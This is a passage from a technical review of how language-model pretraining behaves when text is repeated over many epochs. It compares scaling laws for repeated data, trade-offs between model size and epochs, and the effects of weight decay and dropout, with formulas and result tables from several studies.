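| Lovelace and colleagues, extended form, C4 | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, simple form, FineWeb | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, extended form, FineWeb | 0.011 | 0.16 |
| Chai and Xiong, CommonCrawl | 0.050 | 0.28 |

The predictions differ by a factor of about 20. Part of the gap probably comes from regularisation, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. They also used Muon, a newer optimiser, but this explains little of the gap. In a separate test with a model of 59 million parameters and 3.2 billion training tokens, going from 1 epoch to 32 raised the loss by 0.75 bits per byte with Muon and by 0.61 with AdamW, the usual choice. A developer who wants to predict the effect of repetition in a particular setup therefore has to fit the constant on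 a few small runs.

Chai and Xiong also combined value and cost into a half-value epoch count, the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth on average half as much as fresh ones:

half-value epoch count ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

In this formula N excludes the embeddings. The measured half-value point was 4 to 5 epochs at up to 20 training tokens per parameter and 10 to 12 epochs at 300 tokens per parameter, and it hardly depended on model size. Because D grows with the number of epochs, the formula has to be solved for R. With 300 million parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, the result is a little over 5 epochs. The effective-data formula with S = 15.4 puts the half-value point at about 25 epochs for every model and corpus, which is far higher than these measurements show.

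The count rises with tokens per parameter because, as the corpus grows, the harm from repetition shrinks faster than the benefit of fresh text. Additional fresh text lowers the loss by less, so repeated text has a smaller gain to match.

The variable z also explains why studies have disagreed about model size. If the corpus is fixed, a larger model has a larger z and repetition harms it more, which is what Xue and colleagues saw with T5. If the corpus grows with the model, z barely changes. Chai and Xiong tested this by giving each model 20 training tokens per parameter and drawing half of them from a subset repeated eight times. On CommonCrawl, repetition raised the loss by 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters and by 0.022 at 1.2 billion. They attribute most of the difference to embeddings, which make up a smaller share of larger models. The formula is also consistent with the finding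 by Muennighoff and colleagues that training for four epochs does little harm. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, z is about 0.6, and the formula gives an increase of only 0.01 bits per byte.

The formula is less accurate when only part of the corpus is repeated, as often happens when developers mix a small specialised collection into a large web corpus. Chai and Xiong tried nine such mixtures on three kinds of text, and all did worse than fresh text. But the formula, scaled by the repeated share, overstated the damage about fourfold. The damage grew more slowly with the number of repeats than the formula predicted, and faster with the share of training tokens that were repeated.

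### An opposite trend with tokens per parameter

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the idea of effective data but let the constant S vary. They trained models from 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens, and they fitted

value of a repeated token = S/(R − 1) × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/S))

S = K × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

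The value formula is Muennighoff and colleagues' formula rewritten per token, but the formula for S is new. It implies that doubling the unique tokens per parameter lowers S by about a quarter, and so does doubling the model's size while keeping that ratio fixed. Repetition is therefore worth less when text is plentiful. Chai and Xiong found the reverse. In their runs, the average value of a repeated token after eight epochs was zero or below at 5 training tokens per parameter and about 0.65 at 300. The two studies count tokens per parameter differently, but both counts rise together for a fixed number of epochs, so the difference in counting does not remove the conflict.

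The fitted exponents also imply that S stays about the same if the corpus is fixed and only the model grows, because the two effects of N almost cancel. But Chai and Xiong found that larger models trained on the same 1 billion tokens reach their minimum loss after fewer epochs. Both exponents are uncertain enough that S could rise or fall moderately as the model grows.

Chai and Xiong suggest that part of the conflict comes from differences in method. Qin and colleagues fitted a Chinchilla law to runs of one epoch, then used it to estimate the value of each repeated run's tokens from that run's loss. Where loss falls slowly with more data, an error of a few thousandths in the fitted law causes a large error in the estimated value. When Chai and Xiong estimated values from a fitted law on their own runs, they saw no consistent trend, and they saw the rise only when they read the values off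 measured loss curves. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that it pushed some of their values above 1.

Regularisation is the other suggested cause. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay for their runs, using values up to 1.6, and found that training for more epochs needed more of it. Heavy weight decay may have prevented the damage where text was scarcest, which would raise the value of repetition at low tokens per parameter and could reverse the trend. No one has run the same grid with and without heavy weight decay to check.

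The law of Qin and colleagues does predict runs like their own well. Letting S vary instead of holding it constant cut the error on held-out runs by more than a quarter. With constants fitted only to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, the law predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger to within about 8 percent. Qin and colleagues also extrapolate to models much larger than any they trained, and conclude that four epochs is the right number only for models of about 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter. Larger models and larger corpora would need fewer epochs.

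A law from Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, also limits how high the loss can go:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that gives every token in its vocabulary equal probability. The last term in h represents overfitting but does not include the number of epochs. The law describes the lowest validation loss at any checkpoint, so it can show that a model is too large for its corpus but not that it trained for too long. Bryant and Liu refitted the law to five published sets of language-model runs, including those of Muennighoff and colleagues, and held back the runs that used the most compute or data. The law had a lower typical error than five earlier laws on all five sets.

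### Larger models or more epochs

When the corpus is fixed and compute grows, a developer can use the extra compute for a larger model or for more epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues advised using somewhat more of it for epochs. They discounted parameters beyond the model size that the Chinchilla law gives for the corpus, using the same formula as for repeated tokens but with a fitted constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4. The smaller constant means that extra parameters lose their value sooner than extra epochs do. For a corpus of 100 million tokens, a model of any size counts as having at most about 32 million parameters.

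They tested the advice on a corpus of 25 billion tokens. A model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law would give, trained for more epochs to use the same compute, reached a lower loss. They also applied the advice to Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters that its developers trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific text. By their law, 40 billion parameters and almost 13 epochs would have been better.

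Lovelace and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their extended law, the best number of epochs rises with compute up to a point and then falls, because the penalty for more epochs outgrows the gain. Beyond that point, the best use of more compute is a larger model trained for fewer epochs. They tested this by training models with the size and number of epochs that each of three laws predicted to be best for the same corpus and compute.

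| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | | Effective data and parameters | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| | | Penalty, extended form | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| | | Effective data and parameters | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
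| | | Penalty, extended form | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| | | Effective data and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| | | Penalty, extended form | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The penalty law gave the best configuration each time. At 500 million tokens, doubling the compute improved the penalty law's model but made the other two laws' models worse. The differences are larger than the noise, since two of the configurations trained a second time came within 0.04 of their first perplexity. However, the test compares only three choices at each budget, so a fourth might have done better, and the largest corpus had only 500 million tokens.

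Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to how Muennighoff and colleagues obtained their Chinchilla constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had published no constants for C4, so Muennighoff and colleagues estimated them from 54 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points on that corpus instead of from their own runs. These constants explain only 71 percent of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' 29 single-epoch runs, which involve no repetition. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those 29 runs, the figure rose to 99 percent.

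The refit also raised the constant that discounts surplus parameters from 5.3 to 3,294, which in practice removes the discount. The earlier value had mostly compensated for errors in the borrowed constants. Without the discount, the law of Muennighoff and colleagues also favours larger models and fewer epochs. This undermines the general advice but not the result of the experiment with 25 billion tokens, where the smaller model did win. However, that experiment compared only two configurations, and its Chinchilla model size came from the same borrowed constants.

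As a third rule, Chai and Xiong propose increasing model size and epochs together. Under their fitted law, the best configuration has 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter, so model size and epochs both grow roughly with the square root of compute. This works until loss stops improving, near the half-value epoch count. The law predicts this limit at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for 500 million unique tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for 1 billion.

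Chai and Xiong's limit on epochs is more convincing than their limit on model size. In their measurements for 500 million tokens, the lowest loss came from the largest model in the grid, with 361 million parameters and 4 epochs. Their grid also stops at 5 training tokens per parameter, and all three of Lovelace and colleagues' best configurations had fewer, from 0.7 to 3.6. The two studies therefore cover different compute budgets. With modest compute, model size and epochs can grow together, and the exact split matters little. Chai and Xiong found that ignoring the penalty for repetition when choosing the split raised the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte. The split matters a great deal when there is much more compute than the corpus can absorb. At 500 million tokens and the larger budget, the 2.2-billion-parameter model had a loss 0.14 nats lower than the Chinchilla choice.

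## Heavy weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if training on the text keeps reinforcing it. Most developers set its strength, λ, to 0.1, following GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Kim and colleagues found that the best value can be about 30 times higher when a model is trained repeatedly on a small corpus. In their experiments, λ also determined whether a larger model did better or worse than a smaller one.

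### The AdamW update

Most language models train with AdamW, an optimiser that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. At each step, training computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss on the current batch rises as that weight grows. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight w: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It then applies the update

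w ← (1 − ηλ) × w − η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term moves the weight against its gradient. Dividing by √v makes the steps roughly the same size for weights with large and small gradients. The factor (1 − ηλ) applies the weight decay.

The main software libraries use this form. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original version, the base learning rate does not multiply λ, so a library value of 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.001 corresponds to 0.0001 in their notation. All values of λ below are in the library form.

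Weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2) × Σw² to the loss, in plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) but not in Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies. The penalty adds λw to each weight's gradient. SGD subtracts η times the gradient, so the new weight is (1 − ηλ) × w minus the usual step, exactly as with weight decay. Adam includes the penalty's gradient in m and v, so it divides the penalty by √v too. A weight with a history of large gradients therefore shrinks less than a weight with small ones. AdamW keeps the decay out of the averages, so it shrinks both at the same rate.

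Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no L2 coefficient makes an optimiser like Adam behave like one with decoupled weight decay. On image classification, decoupling lowered Adam's test error by 15 percent in relative terms. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that L2 regularisation and decoupled decay are not equivalent even for SGD with momentum, a common variant that averages recent gradients.

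*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) offers a possible reason for the improvement. Eventually, shrinkage and updates balance, and a layer's weights stay about the same overall size while their direction changes. With an L2 penalty in Adam, the angle the weights turn at each step depends on the size of the gradients, so some layers learn faster than others. AdamW removes this dependence.

### How learning rate and weight decay combine

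If a weight receives no gradient, AdamW multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. The weight therefore halves after about ln 2 / (ηλ) steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, that takes about 217 steps with λ = 3.2 and about 6,900 with λ = 0.1.

Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens in batches of 64 passages of 4,096 tokens, so an epoch is about 800 steps. With weight decay λ = 3.2, a weight that receives no gradient from the training loss halves in roughly a quarter of an epoch. With λ = 0.1, halving takes almost nine epochs, longer than many of their runs.

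The learning rate η and λ affect the shrinkage only through their product, so tripling the learning rate triples the shrinkage as well as the size of each update. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that each weight is in effect a running average of recent updates, with older updates counting for less, over a timescale of about 1/(ηλ) steps. For networks whose output stays the same when all weights are scaled by the same factor, Wang and Aitchison prove that the whole course of training is determined by this timescale and the ratio of the initial learning rate to the size of the initial weights. Language models have this property only approximately, but the result shows why tuning λ at one fixed learning rate can give a misleading answer.

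Wang and Aitchison also found that the best timescale, measured in epochs, changes little with the size of the corpus. A larger corpus has more steps per epoch, so the best λ falls as the corpus grows. They tested this on image classifiers and on a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for four epochs on a quarter, half and all of a web corpus. They predict that the best λ rises with model size, because wider models need smaller learning rates and the product of λ and the learning rate has to stay constant.

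### Why shrinking the weights could limit overfitting

The traditional explanation is that a model needs large weights to fit its training text exactly. A model that already predicts its training text correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger. This also makes its predictions more confident on new text, where confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Weight decay stops the weights from growing this way. Yang and colleagues' theory of the late rise in loss fits this explanation, since the damage there comes from large weights on patterns that the examples barely determine.

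D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, dispute that the size of the weights is what matters. They trained image classifiers with the same weight decay coefficient λ and different learning rates η. Some runs ended with the same training loss and total weight size but different test errors. Test error depended mainly on the product ηλ and was worse when the product was either too high or too low.

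Their explanation is that decay keeps the training loss above zero, so each batch continues to push the weights in a slightly different direction, which adds noise. They conjecture that this noise steers training towards models whose outputs change little when their weights change, and that such models do better on new data.

Wang and Aitchison's average suggests another mechanism, though they do not propose it. A pattern that occurs throughout the corpus reinforces the same weights at nearly every step, while a detail found in a single passage does so only once per epoch. If the average's timescale is well under an epoch, most of the detail's effect fades before the model reads the passage again. With weak decay, the effects of successive readings add up.

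No experiment has separated these explanations for language models trained on repeated text. D'Angelo and colleagues' evidence about noise comes from images and plain SGD, and their language models made roughly one pass over the text. In Kim and colleagues' loss curves, heavy weight decay made both training and validation loss fall much more slowly at first. Both losses then dropped quickly near the end, as the learning rate decayed, and finished below those of the run with λ = 0.1, so a comparison halfway through training would have picked the wrong setting.

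### Joint tuning on 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when text is limited but compute is not. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. The largest model was about 140 times the size that the Chinchilla rule suggests for that corpus. They planned the learning rate separately for every run and measured loss only at the end.

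In their standard recipe, they kept λ at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. With this recipe, going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75 nats. When all four models trained for four epochs, training loss fell steadily with model size while validation loss rose, which points to overfitting. The architecture may be part of the problem, because the largest model had 16 layers and the next largest had 24.

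For the regularised recipe, they tuned λ, the learning rate and the number of epochs together at every size. Testing every combination would have taken too much compute, so they started from a reasonable guess and trained the neighbouring settings, each one step away in one of the three values. If a neighbour did better, they moved to it and repeated the process until no neighbour improved the loss. The last column below is calculated from the peak learning rate and λ.

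| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Epochs | λ | Steps to halve a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.3 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 289 |
| 300 million | 0.67 | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 144 |
| 600 million | 0.33 | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 217 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.14 | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 217 |

The best λ quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, but the speed at which the weights shrink varies only by a factor of two, with no clear trend. Much of the rise in λ compensates for the larger models' lower learning rates, as Wang and Aitchison's argument predicts. Heavier decay also made longer training worthwhile. For the 300-million-parameter model, the best run with λ = 0.1 used 8 epochs and a learning rate of 0.001, while the best run overall used 16 epochs and a learning rate of 0.003.

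With this tuning, loss fell steadily with model size. Kim and colleagues fitted

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The curve gives about 3.47 nats at 1.4 billion parameters, which is 0.28 below the best standard model and corresponds to a perplexity about a quarter lower. The limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model is less certain, because it comes from fitting three constants to four points. When they repeated the fit with other random seeds, the limit moved by at most 0.02.

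Tuning only the smallest model and copying its settings to the others did not work. With λ fixed at 0.8 for every size, loss no longer fell steadily as models grew, even with the learning rate and number of epochs retuned. With the number of epochs fixed at 16, the gains from larger models levelled off much sooner. Using one λ for all model sizes can therefore make large models look unsuitable for small corpora when the choice of λ is the cause of the poor results.

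### The connection to double descent

Kim and colleagues relate the steady fall in loss to theory about double descent, which can also appear as a model grows. In regression, the error peaks when the model has about as many parameters as there are training examples. The model is then just large enough to fit every example, but usually only by giving some weights extreme values, which also fit the noise. A much larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find one with smaller weights, so the error falls again.

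An L2 penalty discourages extreme weights. According to the theory Kim and colleagues cite, if the penalty strength is optimal for each model size, the peak disappears and larger models always do at least as well. A fixed penalty doesn't guarantee this, because the optimal strength changes with model size. This agrees with their experiments, in which λ = 0.8 worked for the smallest model but did not produce steady improvement across all four.

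The connection is only an analogy, because the theory covers regression with squared error, whereas these models are neural networks trained on cross-entropy with AdamW, whose weight decay is not an L2 penalty. The standard recipe also did not show double descent. Its loss rose at the largest size, and Kim and colleagues trained no larger model that might have shown a second fall.

### The cost in a single epoch

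Heavy decay hurts when text is plentiful. Lovelace and colleagues trained models at four values of λ and refitted their scaling law for each. The table shows how the repetition penalty, P, and the lowest loss the law allows, E, change with λ.

| λ | P | P relative to λ = 0.1 | E (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 0.56 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 0.31 | 2.05 |
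| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 0.03 | 2.79 |

Setting λ = 1.0 cuts P by 70 percent but also raises the loss after a single epoch at every compute budget. For a model with 250 million parameters, the fitted laws predict an increase of about 0.06 nats with 1 billion fresh tokens and 0.14 nats with 5 billion.

Heavy decay can become the better choice when text repeats. Suppose the same model trains for eight epochs on 100 million tokens. If repeated tokens were as good as fresh ones, λ = 1.0 would give a loss about 0.05 nats higher than λ = 0.1. But repetition adds 0.40 nats to the loss with λ = 0.1 and only 0.12 with λ = 1.0, so the loss is about 0.23 nats lower with heavy decay.

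The effective-data formula also fitted better under heavy decay. It accounted for 58 percent of the variation among the repeated runs with λ = 0.1 and 95 percent with λ = 1.0. The penalty law still fitted better, but the improvement supports Muennighoff and colleagues' view that better regularisation should prevent most of the rise.

Moderate decay does little harm in a single epoch and may even help. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on web text and reached a lower final training loss with λ of 0.1 or 0.3 than with none. They attribute this to a larger effective learning rate, because decay keeps the weights small and an update of the same size then changes them proportionally more. A run without decay followed the same loss curve once they raised its learning rate to match, but it diverged in the low-precision arithmetic that developers normally use to save time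 and memory, so decay also kept training stable.

### The crossover

At a fixed number of unique tokens, heavy decay gives a lower loss than standard decay only when there is enough compute for many epochs or a large model. Lovelace and colleagues' law predicts that the crossover between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0 occurs at about 3.2 × 10^18 operations for 250 million unique tokens and about 1 × 10^19 for 500 million. They then trained models with the size and number of epochs that the law recommended for each setting.

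| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | λ | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 0.1 | 350 million | 6 | 23.38 |
| | | 1.0 | 350 million | 6 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 0.1 | 700 million | 5 | 22.91 |
| | | 1.0 | 550 million | 6 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10^19 | 0.1 | 3 billion | 2 | 23.13 |
| | | 1.0 | 1 billion | 6 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 0.1 | 700 million | 5 | 18.52 |
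| | | 1.0 | 830 million | 4 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 0.1 | 5 billion | 2 | 18.16 |
| | | 1.0 | 2.5 billion | 4 | 16.63 |

Near the predicted crossovers, the two settings differ by about 0.02 nats or less. At roughly three times that compute, heavy decay gives a loss 0.13 nats lower with 250 million tokens and 0.09 nats lower with 500 million. Without heavy decay, the extra compute barely helps. On 250 million tokens, doubling compute from 5 × 10^18 to 1 × 10^19 made the λ = 0.1 model slightly worse but lowered the λ = 1.0 model's perplexity by 1.3.

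The evidence is weaker at low compute, because Lovelace and colleagues trained no test model far below a crossover. The advantage of standard decay there is inferred from the fitted curves. At 3 × 10^18 operations, just below the predicted crossover for 250 million tokens, heavy decay already performed slightly better than standard decay.

They also kept the learning rate at 0.0002 for every λ. At that rate, decay with λ = 1.0 halves a weight in about 3,500 steps, or nearly one epoch of their 250 million tokens. In Kim and colleagues' runs with λ = 3.2, a weight halved almost four times per epoch. The same λ therefore gives much weaker decay in one study than in the other. Tuning the learning rate for each λ could move the crossovers.

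### Longer runs with moderate decay

Two studies trained autoregressive models of 0.6 to 1 billion parameters for far more epochs. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens, with λ set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. With λ = 0.1, validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 28 epochs. Results improved with each increase in λ, and average accuracy on six language-understanding benchmarks rose from 46.8 percent with λ = 0.1 to 50.0 percent with λ = 0.5.

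More decay might have helped further, because no value tested was high enough to make results worse. Gao and colleagues describe weight decay as an L2 penalty, but they trained with AdamW, in which weight decay and an L2 penalty differ. Their learning rate was 0.0003, so even with λ = 0.5, decay takes about 13 epochs to halve a weight. They also kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so their runs could not show the late drop in loss that Kim and colleagues saw as the learning rate fell.

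*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without weight decay on a total of 96 billion tokens. When a 1-billion-parameter model read only unique tokens, weight decay brought no benefit, and the model learned faster without it. When the model read 1 billion unique tokens 96 times, removing weight decay made validation loss and benchmark results much worse. Both runs used the same compute, so the difference comes from repetition and not from long training. Diffusion language models were much less sensitive to weight decay in the same test.

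The experiment compares some weight decay with none, so it cannot show how much is best. Together with Gao and colleagues' results, it suggests that ordinary decay reduces the damage from training for dozens of epochs but does not prevent it.

### When heavy decay is the wrong choice

The best λ depends on the amount of compute per unique token. Lovelace and colleagues used their fitted laws to calculate the compute at which each λ starts to outperform the next weaker one.

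| Change in the best λ | 100 million unique tokens | 200 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.5 | 3.5 × 10^17 | 9.0 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^18 |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 3.8 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| From 1.0 to 3.0 | 3.0 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^19 | none in the range studied |

With 100 million tokens, the change to λ = 1.0 occurs at about the compute needed to train a 250-million-parameter model for seven epochs. With 400 million tokens, it takes over ten times as much compute. The thresholds are estimates from separate fits at four values of λ, so their direction is more reliable than their exact values.

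Kim and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated their search on corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens. The best λ rose with model size and fell with corpus size. When both grew in proportion, the best λ stayed near 0.8 and the best number of epochs stayed near 16. These values are a reasonable starting point for a developer with a little over one unique token per parameter, but only if the learning rate is in the range that Kim and colleagues used.

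Adding text can remove the need for heavy decay. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues mixed the 200 million real tokens with billions of tokens generated by models they had trained earlier. The best λ for a new 300-million-parameter model then dropped from 1.6 to 0.1, even though it still trained on the real text 16 times.

Heavy decay also did not help a model that had already been trained. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, a published model with 3 billion parameters, and continued its training on 4 billion tokens of mathematics text. Four epochs on this text improved average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, but raising weight decay did not, so they kept λ at 0.1. The corpus supplied only about 1.3 unique tokens per parameter, a ratio at which models trained from scratch did best with λ near 0.8. The difference probably arises because the model's weights already held what it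 had learned from a much larger corpus. Heavy decay shrinks those weights, and a small mathematics corpus can restore only some of them.

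## Dropout

Dropout adds noise to a model's activations, whereas weight decay limits the size of its weights. Activations are the numbers a network computes from each input and passes from layer to layer. At every training step, dropout sets a random share of them to zero, so a model that trains on the same passage 16 times processes it with a different, incomplete version of the network each time. Developers switch dropout off after training and when they measure validation loss.

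### The formula

For an activation h and a dropout rate p, dropout computes

h̃ = m × h / (1 − p)

Each activation h has its own mask m, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the expected activation unchanged, since (1 − p) × h / (1 − p) = h. Without the division, the next layer would receive smaller inputs on average during training than afterwards.

Suppose a layer outputs 2, −1, 4 and 3, and the dropout probability p is 0.25. If only the third number drops out, the next layer receives 2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4, which sum to 5.33. If only the second drops out, the sum is 12. The sum averages 8 over random masks, the same as without dropout.

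The noise has variance h² × p/(1 − p), so its standard deviation rises from a third of the activation at p = 0.1 to the full size of the activation at p = 0.5. Dropout preserves the expected activation only at the point where it is applied, because later layers apply non-linear functions, whose average output generally differs from their output on the average input.

Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Drop Dropout* that the original 2012 method left the activations unscaled during training and multiplied them by 1 − p afterwards. The software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow instead divide by 1 − p during training, as in the formula above.

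### Where transformers apply it

Almost all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, each position in the text collects information from earlier positions, using attention weights that sum to 1. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, expanding its activations into a larger set and then compressing them. The network adds each layer's output to that layer's input, which is called a residual connection.

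Attention dropout zeroes some of the attention weights. If a position gives three earlier words weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and dropout at p = 0.1 zeroes the first, the weights become 0, 0.22 and 0.11, so the layer collects much less information at that step. Feed-forward dropout zeroes some of the expanded activations in the middle of the layer. Gao and colleagues' model has 3,072 of these, so a rate of 0.1 removes about 307 at every position in every layer. Residual dropout zeroes part of a layer's output before the network adds it to the input, so the input still passes through intact.

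### Why it could reduce overfitting

Dropout may reduce overfitting by preventing co-adaptation, in which activations become useful only in particular combinations. Such combinations can fit the training text exactly but fail on new text. Because dropout can remove any activation during training, the others have to remain useful without it, so the network should learn to store the same information in several places.

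Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether facts stored in several places are harder to change, as this idea implies. They trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, with and without dropout, then tried to alter the facts the models had learned. As expected, a method that changes weights worked better on the models trained without dropout, but a method that changes activations worked equally well on both, so the evidence is mixed.

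The other explanation treats dropout as an average over many networks. A network with n activations that can drop out contains 2^n possible subnetworks, all sharing the same weights, and each training step trains a random sample of them. The full network then approximates their average prediction. If dropout acts only just before the final layer, the full network's final-layer scores exactly equal the average of the subnetworks' scores, because these scores are a weighted sum of the activations.

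In Yang and colleagues' theory, differences between models cause the rise in loss after many epochs, so averaging should help most then. But dropout does not give the full benefit of averaging separate models. qlabs-eng's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest for the lowest validation loss on 100 million tokens, started from a model trained with dropout of 0.1 and a loss of 3.402. Averaging eight such models lowered the loss to 3.264. Subnetworks that share weights probably make more similar errors than models trained separately.

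Both explanations imply that dropout hinders training when there is little overfitting to prevent, because the network still has to learn despite the noise and with only part of its capacity at each step.

### Methods that resemble dropout

Token masking hides whole words from the model, while dropout leaves every input word in place and removes part of the network's internal processing of it. Attention dropout comes closest to masking, but it hides a word only from one position in one attention head of one layer. Gao and colleagues use the name "token dropout" for a form of token masking. BPE-dropout changes how the tokeniser splits words, so the same word can appear as different tokens in different epochs. Chai and Xiong found it useful only under heavy repetition.

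Layer dropout skips entire layers for randomly chosen passages. Its main advantage is speed, because the skipped layers are not computed. Elhoushi and colleagues tested it at 20 tokens per parameter. A plain rate of 0.1 raised validation loss from 2.294 to 2.367 nats in a model with 271 million parameters, and from 2.110 to 2.170 in one with 503 million. They then raised the rate towards the deeper layers and lowered it over the course of training. Models trained with this schedule reached similar or lower loss than full networks trained for the same number of steps, and used up to 25 percent less compute. These experiments concern compute efficiency and do not show whether layer dropout limits overfitting on repeated text.

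### Training for a single epoch

Dropout was common when language models trained on small corpora. Kim and colleagues note that the best models on the Penn Treebank, a benchmark with about a million words of training text, relied on it. The usual dropout rate fell from 0.5 in the original 2012 paper to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5. According to Elhoushi and colleagues, Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM, both from 2022, differed in that OPT still used dropout, while PaLM used it only in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. By then most large models trained for a single epoch, so there was little overfitting for dropout to prevent.

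Liu and colleagues tested whether leaving out dropout was the right decision. They trained BERT on 10 billion tokens of web text, and two autoregressive Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on the Pile, a deduplicated mixed corpus. They compared no dropout with dropout in both the attention and feed-forward layers, at a rate of 0.1 for BERT and 0.3 for the Pythia models.

They also tried early dropout, which is active for only the first 35 percent of training. It is meant to help models that learn too little from their data, rather than to reduce overfitting.

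The models without dropout had the lowest loss on held-out text. The Pythia models without dropout did better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, across 67 grammatical phenomena. After fine-tuning, BERT without dropout was better at answering reading-comprehension questions and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout was also worse than no dropout. In a separate test on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 but still slowed learning.

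These results support training without dropout when a model sees its text once, but they provide little evidence about training on scarce text. The larger Pythia model trained for at most 1.5 million steps on batches of four passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so it saw no more than about 9 tokens per parameter, all from new text. Liu and colleagues limit their advice to a single epoch, and they used dropout when fine-tuning on the reading-comprehension questions because that took more than one epoch.

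### Training for many epochs

In 2023, Xue and colleagues tried several common regularisation methods on T5 models trained repeatedly on the same text, and only dropout helped substantially. They also found that developers can switch it on after the first few epochs, which lets the model learn quickly at first. This schedule is the reverse of early dropout, and it adds noise when the model has begun to memorise.

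Larger models needed the dropout rate tuned again, which takes a lot of compute. Xue and colleagues proposed tuning it on a mixture-of-experts model, which has many parameters but uses only some of them for each token. One such model overfitted to almost the same degree as a conventional model with a similar number of parameters, using about a third of the compute.

Gao and colleagues tested dropout with the same 120-epoch setup they used for weight decay, applying rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 separately to the attention layers and the feed-forward layers. Attention dropout of 0.1 was enough to stop validation loss from rising, but it barely improved benchmark accuracy. Feed-forward dropout of 0.1 or 0.3 improved both validation loss and accuracy, while 0.5 was too much. The table compares feed-forward dropout of 0.1 with stronger weight decay and with the baseline, which used λ = 0.1. Scores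 are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Weight decay, λ = 0.5 | Feed-forward dropout, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-e | 40.04 | 44.27 | 44.09 |
| HellaSwag | 39.80 | 43.59 | 43.59 |
| Lambada | 44.05 | 50.82 | 56.63 |
| PIQA | 66.05 | 68.28 | 69.26 |
| SIQA | 39.25 | 40.63 | 40.48 |
| Winogrande | 51.78 | 52.09 | 53.75 |
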